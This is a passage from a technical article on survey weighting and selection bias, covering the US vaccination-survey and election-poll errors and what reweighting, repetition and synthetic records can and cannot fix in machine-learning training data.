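The formula also gives an effective sample size that accounts for both bias and variance. A random sample of n people has a typical error of σ/√n. Setting this equal to nine points gives n = 30, so the unweighted data set of 1,000 records is about as accurate as a random sample of 30 people. Kish's formula, which ignores bias, gives an effective sample size of 1,000. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger example, in which a correlation of 0.005 makes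 three million records from a population of 300 million equivalent to a random sample of about 400.

In a random sample, ρ is typically about 1/√N, or 0.001 in a population of a million. It shrinks as the population grows, which is why a poll of 1,000 works about as well for a large country as for a small one. When people choose whether to take part, nothing makes ρ shrink this way. If ρ stays the same as the population grows, the error grows relative to the error expected by chance.

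The formula doesn't determine how ρ changes when someone collects more data. If the pollster gathers 10,000 records from the same source, with the same 90/10 mix, the error is still nine points and ρ grows in magnitude to −0.018. The effective sample size stays at 30, but the ordinary margin of error falls from about three points to one. Meng warns that collecting more data in this way makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

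The error of a weighted average is the covariance between the answers and the product of R and the weight, provided the weights are scaled so that this product averages 1 across the population. In the running example, post-stratification makes the product average 1 within A and within B, so the difference between the groups no longer contributes to the error. But the weights can't remove a link between inclusion and answers within a group.

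Calculating ρ requires the true answer, which is usually what the survey was meant to find out. Vaccinations and votes are exceptions because officials count them.

### The vaccination surveys

Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues' *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* checked three surveys of US adults from the first half of 2021 against official counts. From largest to smallest, they were a survey by Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group, run with Facebook; the US Census Bureau's Household Pulse; and a poll by the news outlet Axios and the polling company Ipsos. The table shows how far each survey's estimate was from the official share of adults with at least one vaccine dose.

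| Survey | Responses | Main weighting variables | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Age, gender, state | 17 points |
| Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | Age, sex, education, race, state, household size | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Age, gender, race, education, region, income, sometimes party | 4 points |

The official count may also be wrong. If it were off by 5%, the Facebook survey's error could be anywhere from 14 to 20 points. Even so, the two large surveys were clearly too high, and their calculated margins of error were far too narrow to include the true figure. In April, the Facebook survey, with 250,000 responses a week, was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

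Part of the explanation is that the weighting left out education. People with no more than a high-school education made up 21% of the weighted Facebook sample but 39% of US adults. They were also less likely to be vaccinated. In the Household Pulse that March, 39% of them had received a vaccine dose, compared with 67% of people with postgraduate degrees.

Adding education to the Facebook survey's weights would therefore have helped, but probably not enough. The Census Bureau weighted on education and race, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues also weighted one wave of the Axios–Ipsos data only by age and gender, roughly copying the Facebook survey's scheme. This made the estimate one point worse, leaving it two points too high, while the Facebook estimate for the same period was eleven points too high.

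So most of the gap seems to come from differences in recruitment or in the questions. Ipsos recruits its panel by post from a list of addresses and gives tablets to people without internet at home. But a survey isn't accurate just because it is small, since two of three other small or medium-sized online polls that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the official figure.

*Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021) replied to an early version of Bradley and colleagues' paper on behalf of the Facebook survey. Reinhart and Tibshirani accepted that the survey overestimated vaccination, but argued that it was built to detect changes quickly and compare places, not for the task on which Bradley and colleagues judged it. A steady bias does much less damage to comparisons. By early May, the survey's ranking of the states had a correlation of 0.8 with the official ranking. They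 calculated that by summer a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states equally well.

They also argued that a growing error doesn't mean the sample is getting worse. In their example, half the population is twice as likely as the other half to be vaccinated and four times as likely to answer the survey. The more responsive half therefore always makes up 80% of respondents. When 10% of that half and 5% of the other half are vaccinated, the true rate is 7.5% and the survey estimate is 9%. When those rates reach 80% and 40%, the true rate is 60% and the survey estimate is 72%. The error has grown from 1.5 points to 12, and ρ has grown too, although each half is as likely to respond as before.

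This is a good answer to the criticism that data quality was falling, but it also shows that a fixed selection bias can distort a trend. In the example, the survey makes vaccination appear to rise 20% faster than it does. Bradley and colleagues found a similar exaggeration in the real data.

Their third objection is that the surveys asked different questions. The two large surveys asked respondents whether they had received a vaccine. Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the answers. Someone embarrassed about being unvaccinated might find Ipsos's question easier to answer honestly. Meng's formula assumes that recorded answers are true, so ρ would count a false answer as selection bias. Reinhart and Tibshirani offer this only as a possibility, since nobody had tried both questions on the same people.

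Later evidence supports both sides. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) found that the Indian version of the Facebook survey had a typical error of 39 points, while a much smaller telephone survey was off by 16. In the US, the Facebook survey was as accurate as a random sample of about 10,000 people for measuring weekly change in the vaccination rate, but only as accurate as a sample of about 15 for measuring the rate itself. It was also much better at estimating the gap between men and women than the overall rate, although it underestimated the gap. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates and found a median error of 9.8 points, usually an overestimate.

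The distinction between levels and comparisons also applies to trained models. A model trained on a skewed sample of patients might rank them correctly by risk but overestimate every patient's risk. It would be good enough for deciding whom to see first, but not for deciding who needs treatment.

### Election polls in 2016 and 2024

National polls were fairly accurate before the 2016 US presidential election, but state polls failed badly, especially in the Upper Midwest. Ben-Michael and colleagues list three explanations from an earlier review: undecided voters moved to Donald Trump late in the campaign, pollsters didn't account for less educated white voters being less likely to respond, and, to a lesser degree, pollsters misjudged who would vote.

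Better weights could have fixed only the second failure. Matching the margins was not enough, because the problem centred on white voters without a degree, particularly in the Midwest, whose votes had shifted. When Ben-Michael and colleagues used a national poll from that October to predict each state's vote, matching combinations of variables gave better predictions than raking alone.

Pollsters knew about this problem by 2024, but demographic matching still left a large bias. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) studied the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 US adults. The survey's organisers draw people from census data and find a similar member of an online panel for each one, so the sample resembles the adult population on traits such as sex and race before any weighting.

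The match did not extend to how people voted. Among respondents whom records confirmed as voters, the sample underestimated Trump's share of the vote by more than ten standard deviations in the states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas. In states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, the errors were within the usual margin, mainly because small samples make that margin wide. The average correlation between supporting Trump and being in the sample was −0.0030, compared with −0.0045 in 2016.

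The effective sample size was between 12 and 22 in every state. Texas's 4,222 respondents were equivalent to a random sample of 19, and Wyoming's 88 to a random sample of 17. These figures include respondents who didn't vote, so some of the error comes from turnout. Chooi analyzed the sample before weighting because the published weights use the election result itself, which would have hidden the error. The study is therefore evidence about matching on demographics, and a pollster who also weighted on past vote might have done better.

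Chooi also corrected the 2024 estimates with the correlation measured in 2016, without using any results from 2024. The typical error in Trump's share across the states fell from 13 points to 5. This worked because supporters of the same candidate were missing from the sample to a similar degree in both years, though nothing in the sample indicated this.

### Five predictions for training data

The survey evidence suggests five things that we should see when developers reweight their training data or fill gaps with synthetic records.

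1. **Correct only on variables tied to both inclusion and outcome.** For a trained model, the outcome is the correct response to a given input. Balancing medical questions by language should help if patients who speak different languages describe symptoms differently. Balancing them by the type of phone used to send them should do nothing useful, however skewed the phones are. A general-purpose model complicates this, because the same data serve many tasks. Balancing by dialect might improve speech recognition while adding only noise to arithmetic.

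2. **Heavy weights on a few records cost precision.** If B had only 10 records in the running example instead of 100, each would need a weight of about 36, and the effective sample size after weighting would be 61 instead of 500. Models trained with such weights should vary more depending on which B records happened to be in the data. Below some number of records, a partial correction should work better than a full one.

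3. **An empty cell cannot be reweighted, so whatever fills it is an assumption.** If a data set has no questions about childbirth in Hausa, a generator has to work from something else, such as English questions about childbirth or Hausa questions about other conditions. The new records should help to the extent that this outside information is right for Hausa speakers. Generating more of them is no substitute for checking that it is.

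4. **Right proportions do not repair wrong records inside a cell, and more of the same data hardens the error.** If the 100 records from B came from the clinic's mailing list, a generator that imitates them can supply 500 more and bring the data to a perfect 60/40 split. The estimate will still be twelve points too high, now with 1,500 records behind it. A model trained on such data should make the same mistakes more consistently. Tests drawn from the same source would not reveal them.

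5. **Errors in the stated totals pass into the result.** Bradley (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating selection bias in probability and nonprobability samples*, calls uncertainty about the population "an under-appreciated source of error". Developers often have no census to consult, and an expert's guess about future requests may be far off. The damage should be greatest when the model is too simple to learn each group's pattern separately. If the developer uses the same wrong totals to weight the test results, the score will be wrong as well.

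## Reweighting the data that train a model

To apply survey weights in training, a developer multiplies each record's loss by that record's weight. Write xᵢ for the input of record i, such as a patient's description of symptoms, yᵢ for its label, and ℓ for the loss on one record. Training then searches for the model f that minimises

L(f) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Machine learning researchers call this *importance weighting*. The weight of a record with input x is q(x)/p(x), where p(x) is the share of such inputs in the training data and q(x) is their share in the target population. If the data and the population differ only in their mix of groups, these weights equal the post-stratification weights, which are 0.667 for group A and 4 for group B in the running example.

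To see what this loss measures, write ℓ(x) for the model's average loss on cases with input x. With many records, the weighted loss approaches

Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × ℓ(x) = Σ q(x) × ℓ(x),

which is the average loss in the target population. This works only if a given input leads to each label equally often in the data and in the population. *Covariate shift* is the name for that situation, in which the mix of inputs differs but their relation to the labels doesn't. The assumption plays the same role as exchangeability in a survey.

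### When a model needs the weights

Shimodaira (2000) found in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* that, with plenty of data, weighting helps only if the model is too simple to express the true relation between inputs and labels.

In the running example, 30% of A and 60% of B answer yes. A model that must predict the same probability for everyone predicts 33% when trained without weights and 42% when trained with them, the same as the unweighted and weighted survey estimates. A model that can predict a separate probability for each group predicts 30% for A and 60% for B with or without weights, because every record in a group has the same weight and the weight cancels out. The prediction for B has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, whether each of the 100 records counts once or four times. Halving that error would take 400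 records from B instead of 100.

The argument holds for any model that can express the true probabilities. Those probabilities give the lowest expected loss at every input, so they also give the lowest loss for any mix of inputs (Tian, 2024, *Lecture 3*). *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, 2007) states that unweighted training loses consistency under covariate shift, meaning that it stops approaching the best answer as the data grow. That is true only of models too simple to express the true probabilities.

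Survey logic does not hold for data that train a model. If a model can fit each cell separately, the number of records in a cell matters more than the cell's share of the data.

### Why the weights fade in large networks

Large neural networks can usually fit every training example. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained one to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each and class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), the effect had disappeared. On a typical test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave the same answer. Models with the same class weights but different random starting points agreed about as often (78%). The 82% figure compares majority votes over nine runs,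 which are steadier than single runs, but the results still suggest the weights had little effect by the end of training.

The reason is the shape of the usual loss function. Once a network classifies a record correctly, the loss on it is roughly e⁻ᵐ, where the margin m is the lead of the correct label's score over the other. Multiplying by a weight w gives

w × e⁻ᵐ = e^−(m − log w).

A weight of 4 therefore acts like reducing the margin by 1.4, and a weight of 256 like reducing it by 5.5. As training continues, the network can keep lowering its loss by making all its scores larger, so the margins grow without limit and a fixed reduction matters less and less.

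Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a version of this for linear models. If a straight boundary can separate the two classes, training approaches the same boundary whatever the weights, though the weights affect how quickly. Their upper bound on the remaining difference shrinks in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so halving it means squaring the number of steps. If no straight boundary separates the classes, the model has to make some errors, and the weights permanently affect which ones.

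Weights also keep some effect if something stops the margins from growing. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, a penalty on large parameters (L2 regularisation) restored part of the weights' effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training but leaves the margins free to grow, did not. The strength of the correction then depends on a penalty that developers normally choose for other reasons.

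Stopping training early also lets weights affect the model, and it is common in practice. Developers usually fine-tune BERT, a language model from 2018, for three or four epochs. Byrd and Lipton had to train it for more than 100 before the effect of extreme weights stabilized. Their result is a poor guide to short fine-tuning runs, where weights can still change the model substantially.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why reweighting helps early in training. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but the two rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it improved on all four together and could tell them apart by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, a network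 learns differences between common classes faster than differences between rare ones, by a factor of roughly the square root of the imbalance. Weights based on that square root equalise the speeds but don't change the endpoint of training.

### Getting a lasting effect

One way to make weights matter again is to retrain only the last layer of a network. That layer is a linear model with far fewer parameters, so it often can't fit all its data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derived the weight that gives two classes equal error rates in this setting. Suppose the larger class has r times as many records as the smaller one, the smaller class makes up a share π of the records, and δ is the number of features divided by the number of records. The smaller class should then have a weight of

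r + (r − 1) × δ/(2π − δ)

relative to the larger. With 900 records in one class and 100 in the other, the weight is close to 9 if there are very few features. It rises to 11.7 with 50 features and 17 with 100. At 200 features, twice the number of records in the smaller class, no finite weight can equalise the errors.

The formula assumes bell-shaped data and a squared loss, but it also helped on real photographs. When Stromberg and colleagues retrained a classifier that detects straight hair on only 20 records, the formula's weight gave a much lower error on the worse-off class than the plain ratio. With 1,000 records, the two weights were nearly the same, and neither was the best choice.

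Another approach, *Importance Tempering* (Lu, Izzo and colleagues, 2022), changes the margin directly by multiplying the network's scores, rather than its loss, by a factor for each class. For a margin m and factor f, the loss becomes e^(−fm), so a factor of 1/3 triples the margin needed for the same loss, however long training lasts. On a dataset of ten image classes, five of which had one-hundredth as many examples as the others, this raised accuracy on the worst class from 21.5% to 57.2% and average accuracy from 67.5% to 76.7%. The best factor was close to the square root of the imbalance.

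### Upweighting, repeating and discarding

A developer can also change the proportions by repeating B records or discarding A records. The table compares three ways of bringing the running example to 60/40. The last column is for a network that fits all its training data and is trained without a penalty on large parameters.

| Method | Records from A | Records from B | Effective sample size | Effect after long training |
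|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upweight B | 900, weight 0.67 | 100, weight 4 | 500 | Fades |
| Repeat B | 900 | 100, six copies each | 500 | Fades |
| Discard from A | 150 | 100 | 250 | Remains |

Including a record six times adds the same amount to the total loss as giving it a weight of 6, so both methods train a model toward the same objective. Discarding records is different because it removes examples that the model would otherwise have to fit.

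A survey statistician would weight records rather than discard them, because discarding halves the effective sample size compared with weighting. For large networks, however, discarding can work better. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the network assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting did not counteract the imbalance. In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) proved that discarding majority records improves predictions for the minority in a simplified network with more parameters than records. But Stromberg and colleagues found that weighting worked better than discarding in last-layer retraining, especially when data were scarce. The better method seems to depend on whether the model can fit all its training data.

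Maity and colleagues deliberately studied a hard case, in which the two groups need different rules but have the same distribution of inputs, so the model can't infer the group from the input. They note that if the inputs differ, a large model may be able to distinguish the groups and in effect fit each one separately.

### How many records each group needs

A developer who is still collecting data can choose the number of records per group instead of correcting it later. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe the error in group g as

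error ≈ σ²/n_gᵖ + τ²/n^q + δ.

The first term falls as the group's own records, n_g, increase. The second falls as the total number of records, n, increases, and reflects what the model learns from all groups. The third, δ, is an error that more data can't remove. All three constants can differ between groups. If group membership is irrelevant to the task, σ is zero and only the total number of records matters.

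To minimise the average error in the population, each group's error counts in proportion to its population share, γ. At the best allocation, moving one record from A to B makes no difference to the average, which means that γσ²/n_g^(p+1) is equal across groups. Each group's share of the records should therefore be proportional to

(γσ²)^(1/(p+1)).

In the running example, with equal σ and p = 1, the best allocation of 1,000 records is 551 from A and 449 from B. B makes up 40% of the population but gets about 45% of the records, even though the aim is to get the best average, not to treat the groups equally.

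Rolf and colleagues trace this kind of problem to Jerzy Neyman's work on stratified sampling, in which a statistician samples each group separately. Neyman's rule makes a group's share of the sample proportional to its population share times the standard deviation of its answers. If answers vary equally in A and B, that gives 600 from A and 400 from B. The two rules differ because the variance of a survey estimate weights each group's variance by the square of its population share, while a model's average error weights each group's squared error by the share itself, so small groups count for more.

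The exact ratio hardly matters once no group is very scarce. With the total held at 1,000 records, increasing those from B from 100 to 400 cuts the first term of the average error by 57%, while a further increase to 449 cuts it by about another 1%.

Rolf and colleagues found a similar pattern in five data sets covering photographs, skin lesions, book reviews, online courses and incomes. They kept the total number of records constant and varied each group's share. Average error changed little over a wide middle range of shares, although the errors of individual groups could change considerably. In the photograph data set, average error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training images.

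The fitted constants also differed between datasets. For the photographs, a group's error depended almost entirely on how many records that group had. For the reviews, courses and incomes, records from the other group helped too. The estimates of these constants were unstable, and Rolf and colleagues warn against treating them as exact prescriptions.

### Testing prediction 1: which imbalances matter

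The first prediction from survey theory was that correcting an imbalance helps only if the variable is tied both to inclusion in the data and to the outcome. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*. They trained a network to classify red and green handwritten digits as odd or even, then fine-tuned it on sets of equal size with different mixes. The share of red digits made almost no difference to accuracy on red digits, but the share of digits above five made a large difference to accuracy on those digits, since the network has to recognise a digit to classify it as odd or even.

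Results on medical images and online comments were just as varied. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any, but a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its training data included none from that source. Neither a group's scarcity in the earlier training data nor the model's initial accuracy on that group reliably predicted how much extra records would help.

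A better predictor was how differently the model represented the groups. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, its internal representation, before making a prediction. Alloula and colleagues compared the distributions of these representations for members of different groups with the same label. If the two distributions differ by at most ε (on a scale from 0 to 1), changing the mix of training data can alter a group's accuracy by at most 2ε more than it alters overall accuracy. They proved this for models that keep their internal representation fixed, and found a similar relation when they trained whole networks.

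They then used the measure to make predictions about two large radiology models. Balancing the fine-tuning data by the type or angle of the X-ray raised average group accuracy by two to three percentage points, while balancing by gender or race had very little effect.

This supports the first prediction but changes what "tied to the outcome" means. Weighting matters in a survey when the groups have different average answers, but for a flexible model it matters when the groups need different prediction rules. For example, older patients may have a disease far more often than younger ones yet show the same signs on an X-ray. A survey of the disease's prevalence must then correct for age, but a classifier may not need to. However, the effects were often small, and all the tasks had only two possible labels. Even if one broad division by race doesn't matter, the smaller groups within it might.

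### Testing prediction 2: the cost of heavy weights

The second prediction was that heavy weights on a few records reduce precision, so a partial correction should work better than a full one below some number of records. An experiment by Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, fits this prediction well. They trained networks on images of ten kinds of clothing, with 6,000 examples of each common class and six of each rare one. At such ratios, a network can give all the rare classes the same probability whatever the image, which they call *minority collapse*.

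Repeating the rare images helped. In a network with three common classes, accuracy on the rare ones rose from 15% to 41%. But repeating them 1,000 times, which would have fully balanced the classes, was not the best option in any of six set-ups. Fang and colleagues tried only four rates and reported the one with the best test accuracy. One of the four was no repetition, so the reported accuracy couldn't have been lower than the accuracy without repetition. The results are still good evidence that fully balancing the classes overcorrected.

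Other results complicate the prediction. Rolf and colleagues found that weighting helped most when a group was almost absent, which is when the weights are largest. This is compatible with survey theory, because the bias is also largest in that case and a well-allocated data set still did better than a weighted one. Weighting had little effect on their random forests and made predictions of book ratings worse.

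Stromberg and colleagues' formula goes further against the prediction, since it recommends more than full correction when records are scarce. But it aims to equalise the errors of two classes, not to minimise the average error. A developer who wants this may accept a noisier model to narrow the gap between the classes. None of these studies isolates how much a weighted model changes when the data contain different minority records, which would be the most direct test.

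### Mixtures and repeated text in language models

Developers of language models usually weight whole sources. They sort text into categories such as web pages, code or news in Hausa, then decide what share of the training text comes from each. If Hausa makes up 0.1% of the available text but 1% of the training text, each Hausa sentence counts about ten times as much as it otherwise would.

These *mixture weights* should have a more lasting effect than the class weights in Byrd and Lipton's experiment. Many words can follow the same opening, so a model can't predict its training text perfectly without memorising it. That makes the problem more like Xu and colleagues' case in which no boundary separates the classes.

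Because no census of future requests exists, developers often set the mixture by experiment. *RegMix* (2025) trains hundreds of tiny models on different mixtures, fits a regression that predicts loss from the mixture, and trains a larger model on the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. This is closer to Neyman's allocation than to post-stratification, because the developer chooses shares to minimise an error, not to match known totals.

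A developer who gives more weight to a scarce source soon runs out of new text from it. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists non-English text, high-quality code, mathematics and medical text among the kinds of data in short supply, and treats repetition as a practical response. Suppose a developer has 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Hausa and wants Hausa to make up 1% of a training run of 1 trillion tokens. The model then has to train on every Hausa text ten times.

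Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, estimated what such repeats are worth. Up to four passes were almost as good as the same amount of new text. In their formula, U tokens that a model reads once and then R more times are worth about

U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

new tokens. For the Hausa text, four passes are worth 3.7 billion tokens and ten are worth 7.8 billion. No number of passes is worth more than 16.4 billion. The formula comes from runs that repeated the whole data set, so it is only a rough guide to repeating one source within a mixture.

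Copying a record in a survey adds no information, but repeating text does help a language model, because a single pass leaves much of the text unlearned. Repetition therefore lets the model learn more from the same records, but it doesn't fill any gaps in what they cover.

Too much repetition can also do harm, as the second prediction suggests. Hernandez and colleagues repeated 0.1% of a model's data 100 times, so that those copies made up a tenth of the training text (*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, 2022). The 800-million-parameter model performed only as well as a model half its size.

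*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves that, for linear regression, the limit on useful repeats rises with the size of the data set. If language models behave the same way, the scarcest languages will benefit least from repetition. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, found that with limited text and many passes, the best regularisation penalty on large parameters was about 30 times the usual one. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) addresses how often to repeat a single domain, and *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) covers how to choose the number of repeats for models of different sizes.

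Repetition also makes small mixture experiments misleading. A pilot run of 10 billion tokens with 1% Hausa needs 100 million Hausa tokens, so the model trains on each text at most once. In a full run of 1 trillion tokens with the same share, it trains on each text ten times. The mixture that looked best in the pilot may therefore contain too much Hausa for the full run. The developer can avoid this by cutting the pilot's supply of Hausa to 10 million tokens, so that the pilot also uses each text ten times.

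## Adding synthetic records where real ones are scarce

A developer who has 100 records from B and wants 600 can use a generator to produce 500 new records that resemble the real ones without copying them, instead of repeating each real record six times. How much the new records help depends largely on what information the generator supplies about B that the 100 real records don't contain.

### What a perfect generator would add

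Imagine a perfect generator, whose synthetic records follow exactly the same distribution as real people from B. Write ℓ_A and ℓ_B for a model's average loss in each group. After the developer adds 500 synthetic records, the expected training loss is

(900 ℓ_A + 600 ℓ_B) / 1,500 = 0.6 ℓ_A + 0.4 ℓ_B.

Weighting each A record by 0.667 and each B record by 4 gives the same expression. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) states the general rule that augmentation and reweighting give the same training objective when the generator is perfect. Any further gain must come from information that the real records lack, or from smoothing, in which new records fill the spaces between the real ones.

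The rule describes averages over unlimited data. With limited data, 500 perfect records would be as good as 500 more interviews, cutting the standard error of B's rate of yes answers from 4.9 points to 2. But 100 interviews aren't enough to determine B's distribution exactly, so a generator could produce perfect records only if it had learned about B from another source.

SMOTE, a widely used method from 2002, is an example of pure smoothing. It takes a real record, finds a similar one in the same cell and creates a new record at a random point on the line between them. For example, it might combine a patient aged 40 with a blood pressure of 120 and a patient aged 50 with 140 to create a synthetic patient aged 45 with 130.

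Real generators make errors, which Ma and colleagues measure by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Let ε be the distance between the augmented data and the data a perfect generator would have produced. Any classifier's error rate differs by at most ε between the two. In the worst case, the synthetic data lower a poor classifier's measured error rate by ε and raise the best classifier's by ε. With plenty of data and a flexible model, training therefore selects a classifier whose error rate is at most 2ε above the lowest possible.

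Only the synthetic part of the data contributes to ε. In the running example, a third of the 1,500 records are synthetic, so a generator with a distance of 0.06 gives an ε of 0.02, and the error rate could be up to four percentage points above the best possible. When training data are limited, Ma and colleagues' bounds include a second term that shrinks as the number of real records grows, but generating more synthetic records doesn't reduce either term.

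They also ran simulations with 15 features and logistic regression, a simple model. The training data held 2,000 positive and 3,000 negative cases from group A, and 1,000 positive and 3,000 negative cases from group B. The test data had equal numbers of cases for all four combinations of group and outcome. The last column of the table gives the difference between the two groups' true positive rates. The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that the model detects.

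| Method | Accuracy | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9% | 28.0 points |
| Reweight to equal cells | 73.5% | 23.6 points |
| SMOTE to equal cells | 75.6% | 21.4 points |
| Reweight, adaptive amounts | 73.1% | 16.7 points |
| SMOTE, adaptive amounts | 75.3% | 14.5 points |

Reweighting alone achieved about 85% of SMOTE's improvement in accuracy. SMOTE uses no outside information, so the rest presumably came from smoothing. When Ma and colleagues cut B from 3,000 records to 60, the results with synthetic records became unstable.

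Their adaptive method, ACASA, starts with no synthetic records and changes the amount in one cell at a time, testing each change on real records held back from training. Among the changes that keep accuracy within one percentage point of the uncorrected model's, it chooses the one that narrows the gap most. It stops when no change narrows the gap by more than 0.3 points. This can work better than making the cells equal in size, because if positive cases in B are harder to recognise than those in A, a model will detect fewer of them even when the data are balanced.

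Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern in COMPAS, a data set on whether criminal defendants reoffended within two years. Adding synthetic records in adaptive amounts narrowed the gap between men and women more than equalizing the cells did. A diffusion model, which is a much more complex generator trained on the same records, performed about as well as SMOTE.

### Internal and external sources

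*Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of augmentation by where the generator gets its information. In bootstrapped augmentation, it learns only from the data set the developer wants to enlarge. In external augmentation, it also uses outside information, such as another hospital's records, a pretrained model or expert knowledge of what causes what.

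Kulynych and colleagues conclude that augmenting data with a bootstrapped generator may help by smoothing but can't systematically correct a mismatch with the target population, because the generator copies any bias in its source. They cite studies in which this augmentation did about as well as simple oversampling or SMOTE, or slightly better.

External augmentation can do more if the source contains relevant information about the target population. Kulynych and colleagues describe two successful cases. In the first, Ktena and colleagues wanted to improve medical image classifiers for groups with few labelled images. They trained diffusion models on outside image collections, including unlabelled images from the hospitals where they planned to use the classifiers, then generated images by specifying the diagnosis and demographic group. Classifiers trained on a mix of real and generated images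 performed more evenly across groups and better at new hospitals.

The other case involves text-to-image models, which often ignore details in a request, partly because the captions in their training data are short and vague. Betker and colleagues trained a separate model on carefully written descriptions and used it to recaption the training images. Image generators trained on the new captions followed requests much more closely. The pictures stayed the same, so the new information came entirely from the people who wrote the detailed descriptions.

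### How surveys borrow information

Survey statisticians have long filled gaps by imputation, which replaces a missing answer with a predicted one. Kawano and colleagues describe an extreme version called mass imputation. Suppose a small random survey recorded people's age and region but didn't ask whether they were vaccinated, while a large online survey of volunteers asked about all three. The statistician fits a model to the volunteers' answers, uses it to predict whether each person in the random survey was vaccinated, and averages the predictions using that survey's weights. The estimate is right only if the volunteers meet the exchangeability condition within each age group and region.

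Imputation can also show how uncertain the predictions are. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin, 2026) describes multiple imputation, in which the statistician creates several versions of the synthetic data, each from a model with slightly different parameters that are plausible given the real data. If the versions lead to different conclusions, the real data were too limited to show which conclusion is right. A developer who draws 500 records from a single fitted generator can't detect this uncertainty, because all 500 share the same errors.

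Small-area statistics, which produces estimates for districts or groups with few respondents, has a "synthetic estimator". It applies each group's rate in a larger area to the mix of groups in a smaller one, without creating artificial records. If 30% of group A and 60% of group B say yes nationally, the synthetic estimate for a county that is 70% A and 30% B is 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 60%, or 39%, even if nobody in the county was surveyed. The estimate is precise because it uses the whole national sample, but it is biased if people in the county differ from people in the same group elsewhere.

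A composite estimator combines a precise but possibly biased estimate with a noisy one from the area's own respondents. Kawano and colleagues review a version that averages a random sample with a sample of volunteers. It weights them by mean squared error (MSE), which is the variance plus the square of the bias. The random sample gets a weight of

W = MSE_volunteers / (MSE_volunteers + MSE_random),

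and the volunteers get the rest. The worse the volunteers' data, the more the estimate relies on the random sample.

### How many real records a synthetic one is worth

The same reasoning shows when synthetic records improve an estimate of B's rate of yes answers. The true rate is 60%, so a single answer has variance 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. An estimate from the 100 real records alone has a mean squared error of 0.24/100 = 0.0024.

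Now add 500 synthetic records from a generator whose rate is wrong by b, and count every record equally. The variance falls to 0.24/600, or 0.0004, but five-sixths of the records carry the generator's error. Therefore

MSE = 0.0004 + (5b/6)².

If the generator is off by 5 points, the result is 0.0021, slightly better than using the real records alone. If it is off by 10 points, the result is 0.0073, three times as bad as using the real records alone. The two approaches break even when the generator is off by about 5.4 points.

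These figures assume that real and synthetic answers have the same variance, that all 600 records are independent draws, and that the generator's error does not depend on which 100 people the survey reached.

A composite estimator would make better use of the poor generator. With an error of 10 points, the synthetic records alone have a mean squared error of 0.24/500 + 0.01, or 0.0105. The formula gives 81% of the weight to the 100 real records and 19% to the 500 synthetic ones, so each synthetic record counts about 1/22 as much as a real one. The combined estimate has a mean squared error of 0.0020, which is lower than that of the real records alone.

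| Generator's error | MSE, all records equal | Best weight per synthetic record | MSE, best weight | Worth of the 500 in real records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0004 | 1 | 0.0004 | 500 |
| 5 points | 0.0021 | 1/6 | 0.0013 | 81 |
| 10 points | 0.0073 | 1/22 | 0.0020 | 23 |
| 20 points | 0.0282 | 1/84 | 0.0023 | 6 |

Producing more synthetic records soon stops helping, because however many a generator supplies, they never help more than 0.24/b² real ones would, where b is the generator's error. That limit is 96 real records for an error of 5 points and 24 for an error of 10. If a generator is off by 10 points, finding 25 more real people from B therefore helps more than any number of synthetic records.

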